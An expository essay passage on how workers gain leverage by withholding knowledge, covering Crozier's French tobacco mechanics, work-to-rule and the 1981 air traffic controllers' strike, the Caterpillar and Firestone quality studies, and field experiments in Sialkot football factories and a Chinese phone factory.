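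The rules also covered breakdowns, but only their consequences, and could not set how long a repair should take. If a machine stopped for less than an hour and a half, its operators had to work harder afterwards to make up the lost output. If it stopped for longer, they went to an annexe to do duller work for less pay, or moved to other machines in order of seniority.

That mattered a great deal to the operators, who received their full wage only if they reached 85 percent of the norm, whatever the cause of the shortfall. Suppose the norm applies to an eight-hour day and an operator exactly keeps up with it while her machine is running. She can lose 72 minutes before her pay suffers. If a mechanic takes an hour and twenty minutes over a repair instead of an hour, the operator loses part of her wage unless she can work faster for the rest of the day.

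To protect this position, Kuty writes, the mechanics hid the plans of the machines and taught one another the tricks of the trade only while working. They also insisted on their exclusive right to make repairs. Some workshop heads might have been able to fix a machine themselves, but when one wanted to make even a small adjustment, the mechanics objected and cited the regulations. Without this right, their knowledge would have protected them much less, though the missing plans would still have slowed anyone who tried to take over the repairs.

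### What the mechanics gained

The operators resented the mechanics but were reluctant to say so. In the survey reported in *Les ateliers du Monopole Industriel*, only 33 percent of production workers agreed that the mechanics did what they could to repair machines quickly, and 45 percent of the women said the mechanics did not have enough work. About half thought their colleagues got on well with the mechanics, but at least three-quarters said they got on well with their own mechanics.

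The women who ran the machines dealt with the mechanics directly, yet they complained less about slow repairs than the women who collected the output. They may have been careful about what they said, as the poor of Sedaka were in front of their landlords, because they would need the same mechanic the next time the machine stopped. Or they may have seen him at work and known that he was doing his best. The survey recorded opinions, not repair times, so it cannot show how much faster the mechanics could have worked.

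The mechanics and the workshop heads were openly hostile to each other. Nearly half of the mechanics called the heads incompetent. A third of the heads said the same of the mechanics, but another third would not answer, and only 17 percent admitted that the mechanics undermined their authority over the operators. In his chapter *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, Crozier wrote that most heads had given up. They seldom held strong opinions and took no pride in their work, and the few who fought back were the most dissatisfied.

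The mechanics also led the two trade unions, to which 75 percent of production workers belonged. A woman with a grievance about her post might therefore need help from the same group of men who repaired her machine. It is hard to say how much of the mechanics' power came from knowing about machines, since union office would have given them some influence anyway.

The mechanics gained little else from this power. None could become a workshop head, because the company recruited each category of staff separately and let no one move between them. The head office still set the norms for the whole company. The mechanics also could not openly claim their influence over the operators, because it had no official basis.

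### How Crozier explains power

The AcaWiki entry AcaWiki's *The bureaucratic phenomenon* quotes Crozier's objection to earlier writers on management, who had treated workers first as mere hands and then as creatures of feeling. He added that a worker also has a head and is "free to play his own game". His explanation of the mechanics' power starts from what each group could do for or to the others:

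1. Rules remove most of a superior's discretion. A workshop head cannot reward a good operator or move a lazy one, so she has little reason to please him.
2. Some events remain unpredictable, however many rules there are. In the cigarette factories, the main one was machine breakdown.
3. The people who control such an event have power over those whom it affects. The operators wanted quick repairs and only the mechanics could provide them.
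4. This power is greater when few other things are uncertain, because the people affected have nothing similar to bargain with.

In the introduction to a later edition, included in the Portuguese translation, *O Fenômeno Burocrático*, Crozier argued that if a person's power depends on being hard to predict and on controlling something that others need, he will try to make himself indispensable and keep his methods hidden. Writing down a repair procedure would let other people predict how long the repair should take, even if they could not do it themselves.

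When people complain about the privileges of a group like the mechanics, a bureaucracy naturally responds by writing more rules and moving more decisions to the top. Crozier argued that this makes the remaining uncertainties rarer and so strengthens whoever controls them. A manager trying to weaken the mechanics might do better to give the workshop heads some discretion. In one factory, the heads were younger and better trained than in the others, but both they and their operators were less content. Better supervisors evidently did not solve the problem when they had nothing to decide, though a single factory is thin evidence.

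Control of breakdowns does not always bring power, however. The historian Chatzis, in *Rationalizing maintenance activities within French industry during the Trente Glorieuses (1945-75)*, quotes a French engineer named Rousset, who remembered that production departments in the 1930s treated heads of maintenance as dogsbodies. Although Rousset was talking about department heads rather than mechanics, his experience suggests that the tobacco mechanics needed more than unreliable machines to gain power. They also had an exclusive right to do repairs and complete job security, so their managers could not use the methods that Taylor had used at Midvale. Crozier warned that his model came from French data, and thought that a French dislike of personal dependence had helped to produce such rigid rules.

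### What would have ended the mechanics' power

Crozier held that experts keep this kind of power only as long as nobody can reduce their work to rules. French engineers were already trying to do that for repairs. According to Chatzis, they proposed between the wars that a planning office should prepare each repair, supply the drawings and estimate the time. They also recommended a logbook for every machine, listing each fault, the repair made, and the estimated and actual times. In the tobacco factories, such a log would have helped to replace the hidden plans and would have exposed a mechanic who regularly took twice as long as the others. But management would have needed the mechanics to fill it in honestly, or someone else who understood the work well enough to check it.

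Progress was slow, mostly for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Repairs vary far more than production work, so engineers looking for savings had started with production. Chatzis writes that at meetings on maintenance in 1949 and 1950, they discussed how to prevent breakdowns instead. One of them, Vallée, said that well-organised American firms assigned 80% of their maintenance staff to prevention and 20% to repairs, while even the most progressive French firms did the reverse. French maintenance departments were so busy repairing breakdowns that they had no time to prevent them.

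Preventing breakdowns would have weakened the mechanics even if they had kept all their knowledge secret. If a machine stops once a month instead of every day, its operators depend much less on the man who repairs it. Management could also have bought spare machines, or sent small repairs to the outside workshops that already did the large ones. All of these changes would have cost money, and a company with a state monopoly had no competitor to force it to act.

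## Work-to-rule, and the air traffic controllers dismissed in 1981

The French tobacco mechanics used the regulations to keep other people away from their machines. Workers can also slow the work itself by working to rule. American air traffic controllers did this in 1968. In 1981 they went on strike instead, and the government dismissed more than 11,000 of them.

### Why obeying the rules slows the work

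Suppose a bus company requires its drivers to leave every stop on time, to wait until all passengers have sat down, and to report any fault and wait for a mechanic. A driver can do all of this on a quiet day, but on a busy day he cannot both leave on time and wait for everyone to sit. The rulebook does not rank the two rules, so he uses his judgement. He waits for a man with a stick but not for a group of teenagers, and if a reading lamp fails, he keeps driving and reports it at the end of his shift. He makes hundreds of these decisions a day, and nothing in his contract obliges him to make them well.

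If a bus driver stops using his own judgment and follows every rule, the service slows down. The rules don't cover every case, so when he meets one they omit, he can stop and ask for instructions. The safety rules allow for the worst case, so following them on an ordinary day takes longer than necessary. Where two rules conflict, he can follow the slower one. The delays then grow, because more passengers are waiting by the time a late bus reaches the next stop, and they take longer to board.

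Scott compared work rules to grammar. Children learn to speak by imitation and practice, and grammar describes what good speakers already do. He thought the same was true of any office, building site or factory. His example was an East German factory whose two most indispensable employees did not appear on its organisational chart. One improvised repairs and made substitute spare parts. The other used factory money to buy soap powder, good wine and other scarce goods, and bartered them for supplies that had not arrived under the official plan.

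Paris taxi drivers have exploited this dependence when they were angry about fares or new regulations. On an agreed signal, they all began to obey the whole traffic code, and the city's traffic came to a halt. The French call this a *grève de zèle*, or strike of zeal. Scott's other example is Caterpillar, the American maker of construction machinery, where workers had devised quicker ways of doing their jobs. During a long dispute, they went back to the procedures the company's engineers had specified, knowing this would slow production and lower quality.

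The Caterpillar workers withheld knowledge in a stronger sense than the taxi drivers did. Any experienced Paris driver knows which traffic rules people ignore, so the taxi drivers weren't keeping anything secret. But a Caterpillar manager who wanted the quicker methods back might have needed the workers to show him what they were.

### Why it is hard to punish

A manager who wants to discipline someone for working to rule has to explain what that person did wrong. He could order his staff to ignore certain rules, but then he would share the blame for any accident. Air traffic supervisors avoided giving such orders explicitly. According to *The Economics of the Air Controllers' Strike*, an article in the left-wing American magazine *Dollars & Sense*, a supervisor whose airport was backing up would often tell controllers to get more "tin" (planes) on the ground and then turn his back. He expected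 them to bring planes closer together than federal rules allowed.

Managers could instead rewrite the rules to match what workers actually do. But workers would have to describe their shortcuts honestly, and regulators would reject some of those shortcuts.

A union weakens this protection when it announces a campaign, because thousands of controllers who start following the manual on the same morning, on their union's instructions, are plainly not just being careful. In June 1978 the controllers' union obeyed a federal court order to end a work-to-rule slowdown that had disrupted flights on and off that spring, according to the official chronology reproduced in AIReform's *This Day in FAA History*. Judges would find it much harder to make an individual controller use good judgement than to make a union call off a campaign.

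### Bulldozers and tyres built during disputes

Caterpillar's contract with the United Auto Workers expired in September 1991, and the two sides did not sign another until March 1998. The union struck twice. After the first strike, members worked without a contract, and union leaders told them to follow orders precisely and show no initiative. In a leaked memo, the manager of the plant in Aurora, Illinois, called July 1992 the worst month for quality that any Caterpillar plant had ever had.

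In *Labor Unrest and the Quality of Production* (2007), the economist Alexandre Mas tried to measure the damage. Much of a bulldozer's quality depends on care that an inspector cannot easily see. A loose bolt will not hold the parts together, an overtightened one may break, and badly applied paint lets the metal rust early. Owners discover these faults over years of use, so Mas looked at the prices of more than 48,000 used machines sold at auction between 1994 and 2002.

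He did not know which plant had built each machine, but he could work out the country from its serial number. Caterpillar built many of the same models in the United States and abroad, mostly in Europe and Japan, where workers were not in dispute. Mas compared American and foreign machines of the same model and year that sold at auction in the same year. He then measured how the price gap between them changed for machines built during the dispute:

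effect of the dispute = (American price − foreign price, dispute years) − (American price − foreign price, other years)

with each gap expressed as a percentage. American machines built in 1990 had sold for almost 4 percent more than their foreign equivalents. Those built in 1991 sold for 2 percent less. Over the dispute as a whole, American machines lost about 5 percent relative to foreign ones. Appraisers also gave them worse reports, and the number that owners resold more than once was about 30 percent higher than for comparable machines. A used American machine sold for about $80,000 on average, so a 5 percent loss was $4,000. Caterpillar built about 100,000 machines in the affected period, which puts the total loss at $400 million or more.

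The result depends on how Mas made the comparison. When he used all the machines, without close matching, he found no fall in price. He attributed this to cuts in American production, which made those machines scarcer and kept their prices up. Close matching removes most of that effect, because scarcity also raises the price of foreign machines of the same model. The explanation is reasonable, but the 5 percent figure depends on it. The relative price also recovered for machines built in 1997, while the dispute was still going on.

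It is also unclear how much of the loss came from working to rule. During the second strike, from June 1994 to December 1995, Caterpillar ran its plants with office staff, new recruits, temporary workers and the third of union members who crossed the picket lines. Their inexperience may explain some of the faults from those months, but the discount also applied to machines that the regular workforce built before and after the strike. Those workers may have been following the engineers' procedures to the letter, or they may have stopped caring, and auction prices don't show which.

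Working to rule did not win the dispute. The union eventually accepted nearly the same terms that Caterpillar had first offered. Mas estimated that the company saved about $500 million in wages during the dispute by refusing the contract the union wanted, and about $1.4 billion if it kept the lower wages afterwards. Those savings probably exceeded the cost of the poor workmanship. Hidden faults are safer for the workers who cause them than open defiance, but they are less useful as a threat. Much of the damage did not show for years, so managers did not bear its full cost while they were bargaining, and the union could not tell how much pressure it was applying.

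Drivers bore some of the risk in a similar case at the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone, whose plant in Decatur, Illinois, had a long strike in the mid-1990s. Krueger and Mas (2003), in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, used several independent data sources to compare the plant's tyres with those from other plants, and with those it made before and after the strike. They found that tyre defects at Decatur rose at the time of the dispute.

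Defects peaked just before the strike began and again when the strikers came back, according to *Labor Dispute Caused Poor Quality Products*, a summary from NBER, the American economic research organisation that published the paper. Some people had blamed the replacement workers' lack of training or the company's new twelve-hour shifts, but the timing means the replacements cannot be the whole explanation. It fits resentful workers taking less care, but it does not show that anyone meant to make a bad tyre, and this was only one plant.

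### Operation Air Safety, 1968

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, and near a busy airport a small change in that distance has a large effect on delays. Suppose planes approach a runway at 150 miles an hour. Each hour, 30 can land if they are five miles apart, or 37 if controllers let the gap shrink to four miles. When 35 planes arrive every hour, the four-mile gap causes no lasting queue, but the five-mile gap leaves five more planes waiting each hour. After six hours, the next plane to arrive has to wait an hour to land.

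Controllers in New York founded the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO) in January 1968, and within six months it had more than 5,000 members. On 3 July its president, Michael Rock, announced "Operation Air Safety". According to Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008), a blog post that quotes an official chronology, Rock said that supervisors at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, were breaking the spacing rules to cope with heavy traffic. He said PATCO's members would now "go by the procedures in the manual."

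On 19 July delays hit 1,927 aircraft around New York, some for as long as three hours, and the jam spread to other cities. The chronology entry in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007) says the slowdown made matters worse, but it mainly blames a neglected system that could not handle the summer traffic. On the day Rock made his announcement, New York's three main airports handled 3,588 take-offs and landings, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Crowded Skies Air System "Has Collapsed" in U.S. "Golden Triangle"*. That is an average of about 50 an hour at each airport, day and night. Strict spacing has the most effect when an airport is this full, but many planes would have been late anyway, so nobody can say how many delays the controllers caused.

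Time's *Less Traffic in the Triangle* reported that the FAA reacted that summer by proposing hourly limits on flights at major airports in the New York, Chicago and Washington areas. In 1981, the agency's main defence was to reduce traffic to what controllers could handle.

The FAA dealt more harshly with controllers who stayed away from work. In June 1969, 477 of them called in sick during a three-day protest, and the agency suspended 80. About 3,000 joined a second sickout in the spring of 1970, which lasted 17 days and ended when a court imposed heavy fines on the union. The FAA suspended nearly 1,000 controllers and dismissed 52. But in 1972, when President Nixon was courting union votes, the White House pressed the agency to let the dismissed controllers reapply. According to the FAA's *A Historical Perspective*, 46 did, and all of them got their jobs back.

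PATCO also kept using slowdowns. In August 1980 controllers at O'Hare airport in Chicago worked slowly for a single day, and the airlines burned nearly $1 million worth of extra fuel, as Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz note in *More Than a Labor Dispute*. By then the controllers had some reason to think they could hurt the airlines without losing their jobs.

### The 1981 strike

In 1981 the controllers' union, PATCO, asked for a $10,000 raise for every controller, a 32-hour week and earlier retirement with a better pension. Its members rejected a $40 million settlement by 13,495 votes to 616. On 3 August about 12,300 of them walked out, although federal law forbade strikes by government employees. Four hours later President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. Only about 875 did, according to *A System in Turmoil*, a chapter of the FAA's own history. The FAA dismissed about 11,400.

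The strikers believed that the airlines could not operate without them, and many thought Reagan was bluffing. On the first day the strike grounded about 35 percent of the country's 14,200 daily commercial flights, but the disruption then eased. Magnuson's *Turbulence in the Tower*, Time magazine's report on the first week, says that 65 percent of airline flights operated on Monday, 67 percent on Tuesday, 72 percent on Wednesday and 83 percent on Thursday. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board visited 45 control facilities in August and September. The board's *Air Traffic Control System* reports that they put capacity at 75 to 83 percent of the airlines' schedule before the strike.

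The FAA managed this with far fewer people. Of its about 16,375 controllers and trainees, only about 4,200 remained. Some 3,000 supervisors went back to directing planes, and the armed forces eventually lent about 800 controllers. Temporary recruits took over clerical tasks such as passing round the paper strips with each flight's details. At O'Hare, a Time correspondent found 15 people on duty instead of the usual 24, and all but one were supervisors.

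Managers made the job easier by cutting traffic. Under a plan that a former head of the FAA had drawn up, airlines had to cancel about half of their peak-hour flights at 22 major airports. Controllers kept planes on the ground until there was room in the air, and left gaps of up to 30 miles between aircraft on their routes. Small private planes could not fly on instruments, which kept most of them out of the system in poor weather. At O'Hare, each arriving plane had to stay 20 miles behind the one in front instead of the usual five.

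The replacements in 1981 worked with much wider gaps between planes than controllers had used to cause delays in 1968. Planes had queued in 1968 because the flights kept coming, but in 1981 the FAA cut many of the flights first, so a small and tired workforce could handle the rest slowly.

The strikers also got little help from other aviation workers. Most airline pilots opposed the strike, and those in the pilots' union kept a closer watch for other aircraft to make up for the shortage of controllers. The machinists who serviced the jets and handled baggage could have quickly grounded most planes. Their leader joined the pickets at O'Hare, but at most airports his members could still get to work, and did.

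### How long recovery took and what it cost

The strikers had predicted that the supervisors, who were generally older and out of practice, would tire. The supervisors did work very long hours at first, and at the radar centre near Atlanta the remaining controllers worked six ten-hour days a week for a year. But the system did not collapse, and the FAA began training a new workforce.

The FAA's training school received more than 45,000 applications within four weeks. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1986), a report by auditors working for Congress, explains that turning applicants into controllers was much harder than finding them. Before the strike, a recruit took four to five years to qualify fully. The government waived some of its requirements to halve that time, but only about half of the recruits passed. The FAA had 13,200 fully qualified controllers in July 1981 and about 3,400 after the strike.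 By September 1985 it had 9,300, so in four years it had replaced about 60 percent of those it had lost.

Passengers also felt the effects for years. The FAA was still rationing landings at the same 22 airports in 1982, and *The Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO) Strike* (2012), an unsigned blog post, dates the end of the last special restrictions to the spring of 1984. Two years later the auditors thought the agency had let traffic grow too quickly, and they recommended new limits until it had enough qualified staff and needed less overtime. The Flight Safety Foundation, which they had consulted, concluded the system was less safe than before the strike, although most controllers and managers in the auditors' survey still rated its safety as adequate or better. In 1989 controllers and supervisors still reported too few qualified colleagues, according to GAO's *Problems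 Facing the Air Traffic Control Work Force*.

Before the strike, the FAA believed that it employed more controllers than it needed, and it later planned for several thousand fewer. The fall in the total number of controllers therefore overstates the damage. The shortage of fully qualified controllers is better evidence, because the FAA missed its own targets for them at all 20 of its regional radar centres.

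Estimates of the airlines' early losses run to about $1 billion a month, and training the replacements eventually cost taxpayers about $2 billion. The settlement the controllers had rejected would have cost about $40 million in its first year, and the FAA estimated that their final demands would cost $681 million. Breaking the strike may have cost the country more than meeting those demands would have. But Reagan's advisers were also thinking about postal workers and other federal unions, which were watching to see whether an illegal strike would work. Like Caterpillar's managers, they accepted a large loss to avoid a settlement they expected to cost more in the long run.

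The controllers lost their union, and almost all of those dismissed lost their jobs for good. The government withdrew PATCO's right to represent them in October 1981, and in July 1982 the union filed for liquidation with $5 million in assets and $40 million in debts. Most of the debt was compensation owed to the airlines for an earlier breach of a court order. The FAA reinstated only 440 of the people it had dismissed. Some members of Congress later proposed rehiring more, but in a GAO survey over 60 percent of the workforce opposed rehiring any.

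### Hard to replace, but not impossible

Few workers are harder to replace than the controllers were, because their skill took years to learn and half of the recruits failed to acquire it. But in August 1981 the government only needed enough people to keep most airliners flying until it could train replacements for the 11,400 it had dismissed. It had the supervisors, the quarter of controllers who remained, and the power to cancel flights. An airline can cancel a flight and run the next day's as usual, but the wet rice in Sedaka would have rotted before the farmers could find anyone else to harvest it. That is why the threshers there won, even though their skill was much more common.

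The controllers were confident that they could not be replaced because their work was so difficult at full volume, but the FAA made it easier by reducing air traffic. They would have been impossible to replace only if nobody else could do the job even badly and the country could not do without it for even a few weeks.

Work-to-rule had protected the controllers better than the strike did, because managers could not easily hand their work to supervisors while they were at their screens doing what the manual required. The strike removed that obstacle, and because it was illegal, it also gave Reagan a reason to dismiss them. The FAA was also better prepared for the strike. In 1968 the union was new and the agency had little experience of this kind of conflict. By 1981 the agency had been through more than a decade of slowdowns and sickouts, and it had a plan ready for running the system without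 most of its controllers.

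## Two factory experiments on workers who hid what they knew

The air traffic controllers withheld their labour along with their knowledge. Two field experiments come closer to isolating the effect of withheld knowledge, because the workers stayed at their jobs and the researchers changed conditions for only some of them. In Pakistan, economists paid workers in some football factories to show their employers what a new tool could do. In China, a researcher put curtains around some production lines in an electronics factory so managers could no longer watch them from across the floor.

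### A better die for cutting footballs

Sialkot, a city in Punjab, Pakistan, makes about 30 million footballs a year. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, counted 135 football firms there, half of them with 25 employees or fewer. The usual ball has 20 hexagonal panels and 12 pentagonal ones. A cutter places a metal die on a sheet of artificial leather, uses a foot pedal to bring a hydraulic press down on it, then moves the die along and repeats. He wastes about 8 percent of the sheet when cutting hexagons, which fit together without gaps, and 20 to 24 percent when cutting pentagons, which don't.

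The economists first paid a consultant $4,125 to find an improvement, but he found none. Then one of them, Eric Verhoogen, happened to see an online video of a machine in a Chinese factory cutting pentagons in an unfamiliar pattern. He and an architect, Annalisa Guzzini, designed a hand-held die that copied the pattern. Neighbouring pentagons share half an edge instead of a whole one, the densest arrangement mathematicians know of. Cutters got about 250 pentagons from a sheet with the old die and could get at least 272 with the new one.

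For a typical firm, this cut the cost of the leather in each pentagon by 6.76 percent. Pentagons use about a third of the leather, and leather makes up about 45 percent of the cost of a ball, so the saving on the whole ball is

0.0676 × 0.33 × 0.45 ≈ 0.01, or 1 percent.

That saving is worth having in an industry with profit margins of about 8 percent. Cutters' wages are only about half a percent of the cost, so slower cutting would hardly matter to the owner. Even if pentagons took twice as long to cut and the owner paid for all the extra time, the median firm would still save $413 a month.

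In May 2012 the economists randomly divided 132 firms into three groups. They gave 35 firms the die, a blueprint and a half-hour demonstration. During the demonstration, the firm's own cutter practised until he got 272 pentagons from a sheet, which never took more than three sheets. Another 18 firms received $300 in cash, the price of the die, and 79 received nothing. The economists expected the first group to adopt the die quickly and planned to study how it spread to the others.

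Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 firms had made more than 1,000 balls with it, as had one of the 79 firms that received nothing. This explains why J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary from a research centre that promotes randomised trials, gives five adopters in one place and six in another. The sixth firm, one of the largest in Sialkot, eventually bought 40 of the dies. It paid its cutters a monthly salary with a bonus, while more than 90 percent of firms paid only by the piece.

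### Why the cutters resisted

In a survey of firms that had the die but were not using it, ten of 18 owners gave their cutters' unwillingness as the main reason. A cutter on a piece rate gained nothing by saving leather, and the new die slowed him down. In later tests, cutters took an average of 2 minutes 52 seconds to cut a sheet of pentagons with the new die, 27 percent longer than the time of about 2 minutes 15 seconds with the old one.

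Atkin and colleagues assumed that pentagons take up a third of cutting time. Each ball would then take 9 percent longer to cut, and a man who worked the same hours would earn about 8 percent less, a loss of about $12 on a monthly wage of $150. If the pentagons took twice as long, he would lose a quarter of his wage, and he could not know beforehand how fast he would become. The owner of a median firm stood to save about $149 a month for each cutter he employed, enough to make up the cutter's loss several times over.

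Taylor's machinists had hidden how fast they could work because they expected employers to cut the piece rate. The cutters in Sialkot worried instead that the rate would stay the same while the work became slower. They had good reason to, since ten of 24 firms left their head cutter's pay unchanged for 13 months, although prices rose by 8.4 percent a year. The reason owners gave most often for not offering extra pay for using the die was that workers would then expect extra for other things.

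Some cutters told their employers that the die saved hardly any leather. Owners could see that the cutters had a motive to say this, but depended on their advice about tools. The economists explained why an owner might still listen, using a model in which the cutter knows which of three kinds of die has arrived and the owner does not.

| Kind of die | Material cost | Cutting speed | Does the owner want it? | Does a cutter on a piece rate want it? |
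|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | Same | Slower | No | No |
| Saves leather | Lower | Slower | Yes | No |
| Saves time | Same | Faster | Yes | Yes |

The cutter recommends only dies that save time. If he calls a die bad, the owner can't tell whether it is useless or saves leather. If the owner thinks a leather-saving die is unlikely, he won't adopt the die. The owner still does better by listening than by ignoring all advice, because the cutter tells him the truth about faster dies. One such die, which cut two pentagons at once, had reached Sialkot in 1994. All 14 owners who remembered how quickly they had adopted it said it took less than six months, and 23 out of 24 recalled no resistance from cutters.

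The evidence on what cutters said about the new die is thinner. Only ten of 22 owners recalled discussing with their head cutter whether to adopt it. Six of those ten cutters had advised against it, and four of those six firms did not adopt it. Some cutters may not have needed to mislead anyone, because they could avoid using the die.

### A month's wage for a demonstration

In September 2013 the economists ran a second experiment with the 31 firms that had received the die and were still making footballs. They reminded every owner about the die and offered another demonstration. At 15 randomly chosen firms, they also explained to the owner why his workers might be resisting. At each of these firms they then offered $150 to one cutter and $120 to one printer, about a month's earnings for each, if they showed the owner within a month that they had mastered the new method. They included printers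 because the new die left the pentagons joined differently, so printers had to change their printing screens.

The economists paid a third of the money at once and the rest after a test. The cutter had to get 272 pentagons from a sheet in three minutes, with a small margin he wasn't told about in advance.

| | Offered the bonuses | Reminder only |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15 | 16 |
| Already using the die | 2 | 3 |
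| New adopters within six months | 5 | 0 |
| Total using the die after six months | 7 | 3 |

Ten of the 15 firms accepted the offer, including the two that already used the die. Five of the other eight then adopted it. The economists based their main estimate on all 15 firms, because those that refused may have had the least to gain. They estimated that the offer raised the chance of adoption by 32 percentage points in the first six months. The effect fell to 27 points over the following six months, when one of the firms that had received only a reminder also adopted the die. The article gives the starting rate of adoption as 13, 16 or 19 percent in different places, and J-PAL repeats the 13 percent figure. The 19 percent figure matches three adopters among the 16 comparison firms.

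Because there were only five new adopters, the economists checked whether chance could have produced the result. They recalculated the effect for all 25,872,000 ways they could have assigned the firms to the two groups. No assignment gave a larger effect at six months than the one they found. The result a year after the experiment was weaker, with about 6 percent of assignments giving a larger effect.

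At one firm, the owner told the research team that he was getting only two to four extra pentagons a sheet with the die. The team timed his cutter, who cut 279 and told them privately that he could get ten to twelve extra. When the owner came in and asked him, the cutter answered, "only 2 to 4 extra panels." The owner then told him to cut a sheet while he watched. The cutter produced 275, and the firm adopted the die. The bonus had persuaded the cutter to use the die properly in front of the owner, but not to tell him how many extra pentagons it could produce.

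A cutter at another firm turned down the offer. He said the owner would not compensate him for the extra panels, and that the bonus was not worth "all the tensions in future."

The payment may also have worked by covering the costs of switching to the die. The economists spent $320 on each firm, including $50 for the owner's overheads. They calculated that a subsidy of this size would have raised adoption by only 1 to 10 percentage points, unless owners had thought the die almost certain to fail. The possibility that the money convinced owners that the economists were confident in the die is harder to rule out, although the economists had been visiting the firms and recommending it for more than a year.

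The experiment also changed several things at once. Owners who were offered the bonuses heard an explanation of their workers' motives, and those who accepted saw a practised cutter test the die at close to normal speed, whereas in 2012 they had seen only a beginner use it. The bonus, the explanation and the test together increased adoption, but the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

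### Faster methods in a Chinese phone factory

The Sialkot cutters hid a saving that would have cost them money. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied workers at a factory in southern China who hid methods that helped their employer, even though their pay did not depend on how fast they worked. The factory employed 14,000 people and could make up to two million mobile devices a week. Bernstein called the company Precision to conceal its identity.

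Precision's managers wanted to see all the work, and they could look across floors as long as several football fields. Each worker's hat colour showed her job, and every line displayed its hourly output on a whiteboard. Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Harvard, placed three Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary recruits. Only three senior managers knew who they were. The students worked there for eleven days and dictated notes during their breaks, which gave him about 800 hours of observation.

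The students' fellow workers soon taught them a "ton of little tricks" for working faster, but told them to follow the posted instructions instead whenever a manager or customer came near. The suggestion boxes stayed empty, and Bernstein noticed that output fell when managers were supervising a line.

One of these tricks concerned the bar-code stickers on the metal covers that protect a phone's circuit board. Under the instructions, a worker had to take a board from its rack, peel off a sticker and fit a cover with both hands, repeat those two steps three more times, and put the board back. After finishing the rack, she had to take out every board again to scan its codes.

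The workers instead scanned the stickers while they were still on the roll, stuck them onto covers laid out in trays of 64, and only then fitted the covers to the boards. A student who learned this method estimated that it made applying the stickers at least four times as fast and scanning ten times easier. Her trainer used the official method when a supervisor was watching nearby and there was little to do, and went back to the quicker one when the workload increased.

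On some lines, workers also put two people at stations meant for one and hid the extra people in a rest area when important visitors came. One student saw a colleague write 240 on the hourly output board without looking at the actual count.

Precision paid a flat rate for each shift, so its workers had no piece rate to protect, unlike Taylor's machinists. They wanted to meet their targets without getting into trouble. If something went wrong while a worker was using her own method, managers would blame the method. To get it approved, she would have needed data she had no time to collect. A training coordinator who had started on the line said that workers often found better ways of doing things, but "we can't make a case for our findings."

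The open floor made this easier, because workers could see a manager's coloured hat from far away. Line supporters, who helped the workers and ranked just above them, acted as lookouts. But the workers may have been wrong about some of their shortcuts. For example, some cut the fingertips off their protective gloves because they thought managers required gloves only for show.

### The curtain experiment

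When Bernstein returned ten months later, he planned to test the effect of making the lines even more visible. He had the factory's engineers hang a curtain between a test line and its neighbour. A worker remarked that they could be much more productive with curtains all the way round, and Bernstein decided to test her idea instead.

The factory was now making plug-in cards that connect computers to mobile networks, on about 16 lines, each with a day and a night shift. Bernstein chose two lines at random and had curtains put around them for five months from the end of June 2009. This gave him four curtained line-shifts to compare with 28 open ones. Managers could still walk in, and the factory's computers still recorded how much each line produced.

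| Defect-free units per hour | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtained lines | 216.0 | 240.0 | +24.0 |
| Open lines | 219.1 | 218.2 | −0.9 |

The curtained lines therefore improved by 24.9 units an hour relative to the open ones, or 11.5 percent of their earlier output. Bernstein described the gain as "as much as 10–15 percent", but his lowest estimate, which allowed for lasting differences between lines and between days, was 14.5 units, or about 7 percent. The usual description of a 10 to 15 percent gain is therefore somewhat generous.

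Workers sometimes do better just because they know they are being studied, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Bernstein argued against this explanation by pointing out that output rose more on the night shift, which thought the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing. But crews swapped shifts about once a month, so workers who had been behind the curtain at night soon worked there by day. The gain lasted five months, which is better evidence against a Hawthorne effect.

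The result still comes from only two lines in one factory. Bernstein could not take the curtains down to see whether output would fall again, because managers did not want to disturb the lines during the busiest season, and by December they were rearranging the factory for new products.

Behind the curtains, workers moved to wherever work was piling up and taught one another their jobs. Previously, they had usually waited for an engineer when an error message appeared, because much of the software was in English. On the first day, a line supporter told everyone to copy down the messages they did not understand. He got an English-speaking manager to help translate them and posted the translations beside the computer so that workers could fix simple faults themselves. The students counted 16 new methods that workers tried in the first week.

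The workers attributed the gain about equally to three things: quick fixes, trying out new ideas, and having fewer interruptions and spending less time hiding. The rise in output is therefore a poor measure of the value of their hidden knowledge. They had also been using many of their tricks already when nobody was looking, and they discovered others only once they were working behind the curtains.

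The methods did not stay secret for long either. After about a month, analysts saw in their reports that the curtained lines were producing more, and people went inside to find out why. A manager can discover a better method by leaving workers alone long enough to prove that it works and measuring their output.

### What unlimited pay could buy

A payment that hardly mattered to the Sialkot firms persuaded some workers to reveal what the die could do, and a much richer employer could have paid every cutter. But the economists could offer a bonus for cutting 272 pentagons because they had invented the die and knew that it could do this. A manager at Precision would have had to suspect that the sticker method existed before he could try to buy it. He could have offered a reward for any improvement, but then workers might have saved up their ideas to sell later, or worried that he would raise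 their targets.

Amit Khandelwal, one of the economists, says in Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics Making Soccer Ball Production More Efficient* that employers may have to give workers a share of the benefits if they want honest advice about new technology. A single bonus may not be enough, since the worker's losses continue. A $150 bonus covers about a year for a cutter who expects to lose $12 a month, but four months for one who fears losing a quarter of his wage.

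The cutter would do better with a higher piece rate, but he has to believe the owner will keep paying it. In the economists' model, the owner has a reason to break this promise once he has seen the die work, so he may have to spend something to make it binding. A worker would have little reason to believe even an employer with unlimited money if no court or union could enforce the rate he offered. The economists avoided much of this problem by paying part of the bonus in advance. They were also outsiders who would not be setting the cutter's pay the following year.

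The Sialkot cutters also had no reason to want their employers to fail. They objected to losing wages, which their employers could make up with a payment. But someone who keeps quiet to protect her neighbours from an army may refuse any bonus.

### What unlimited watching could reveal

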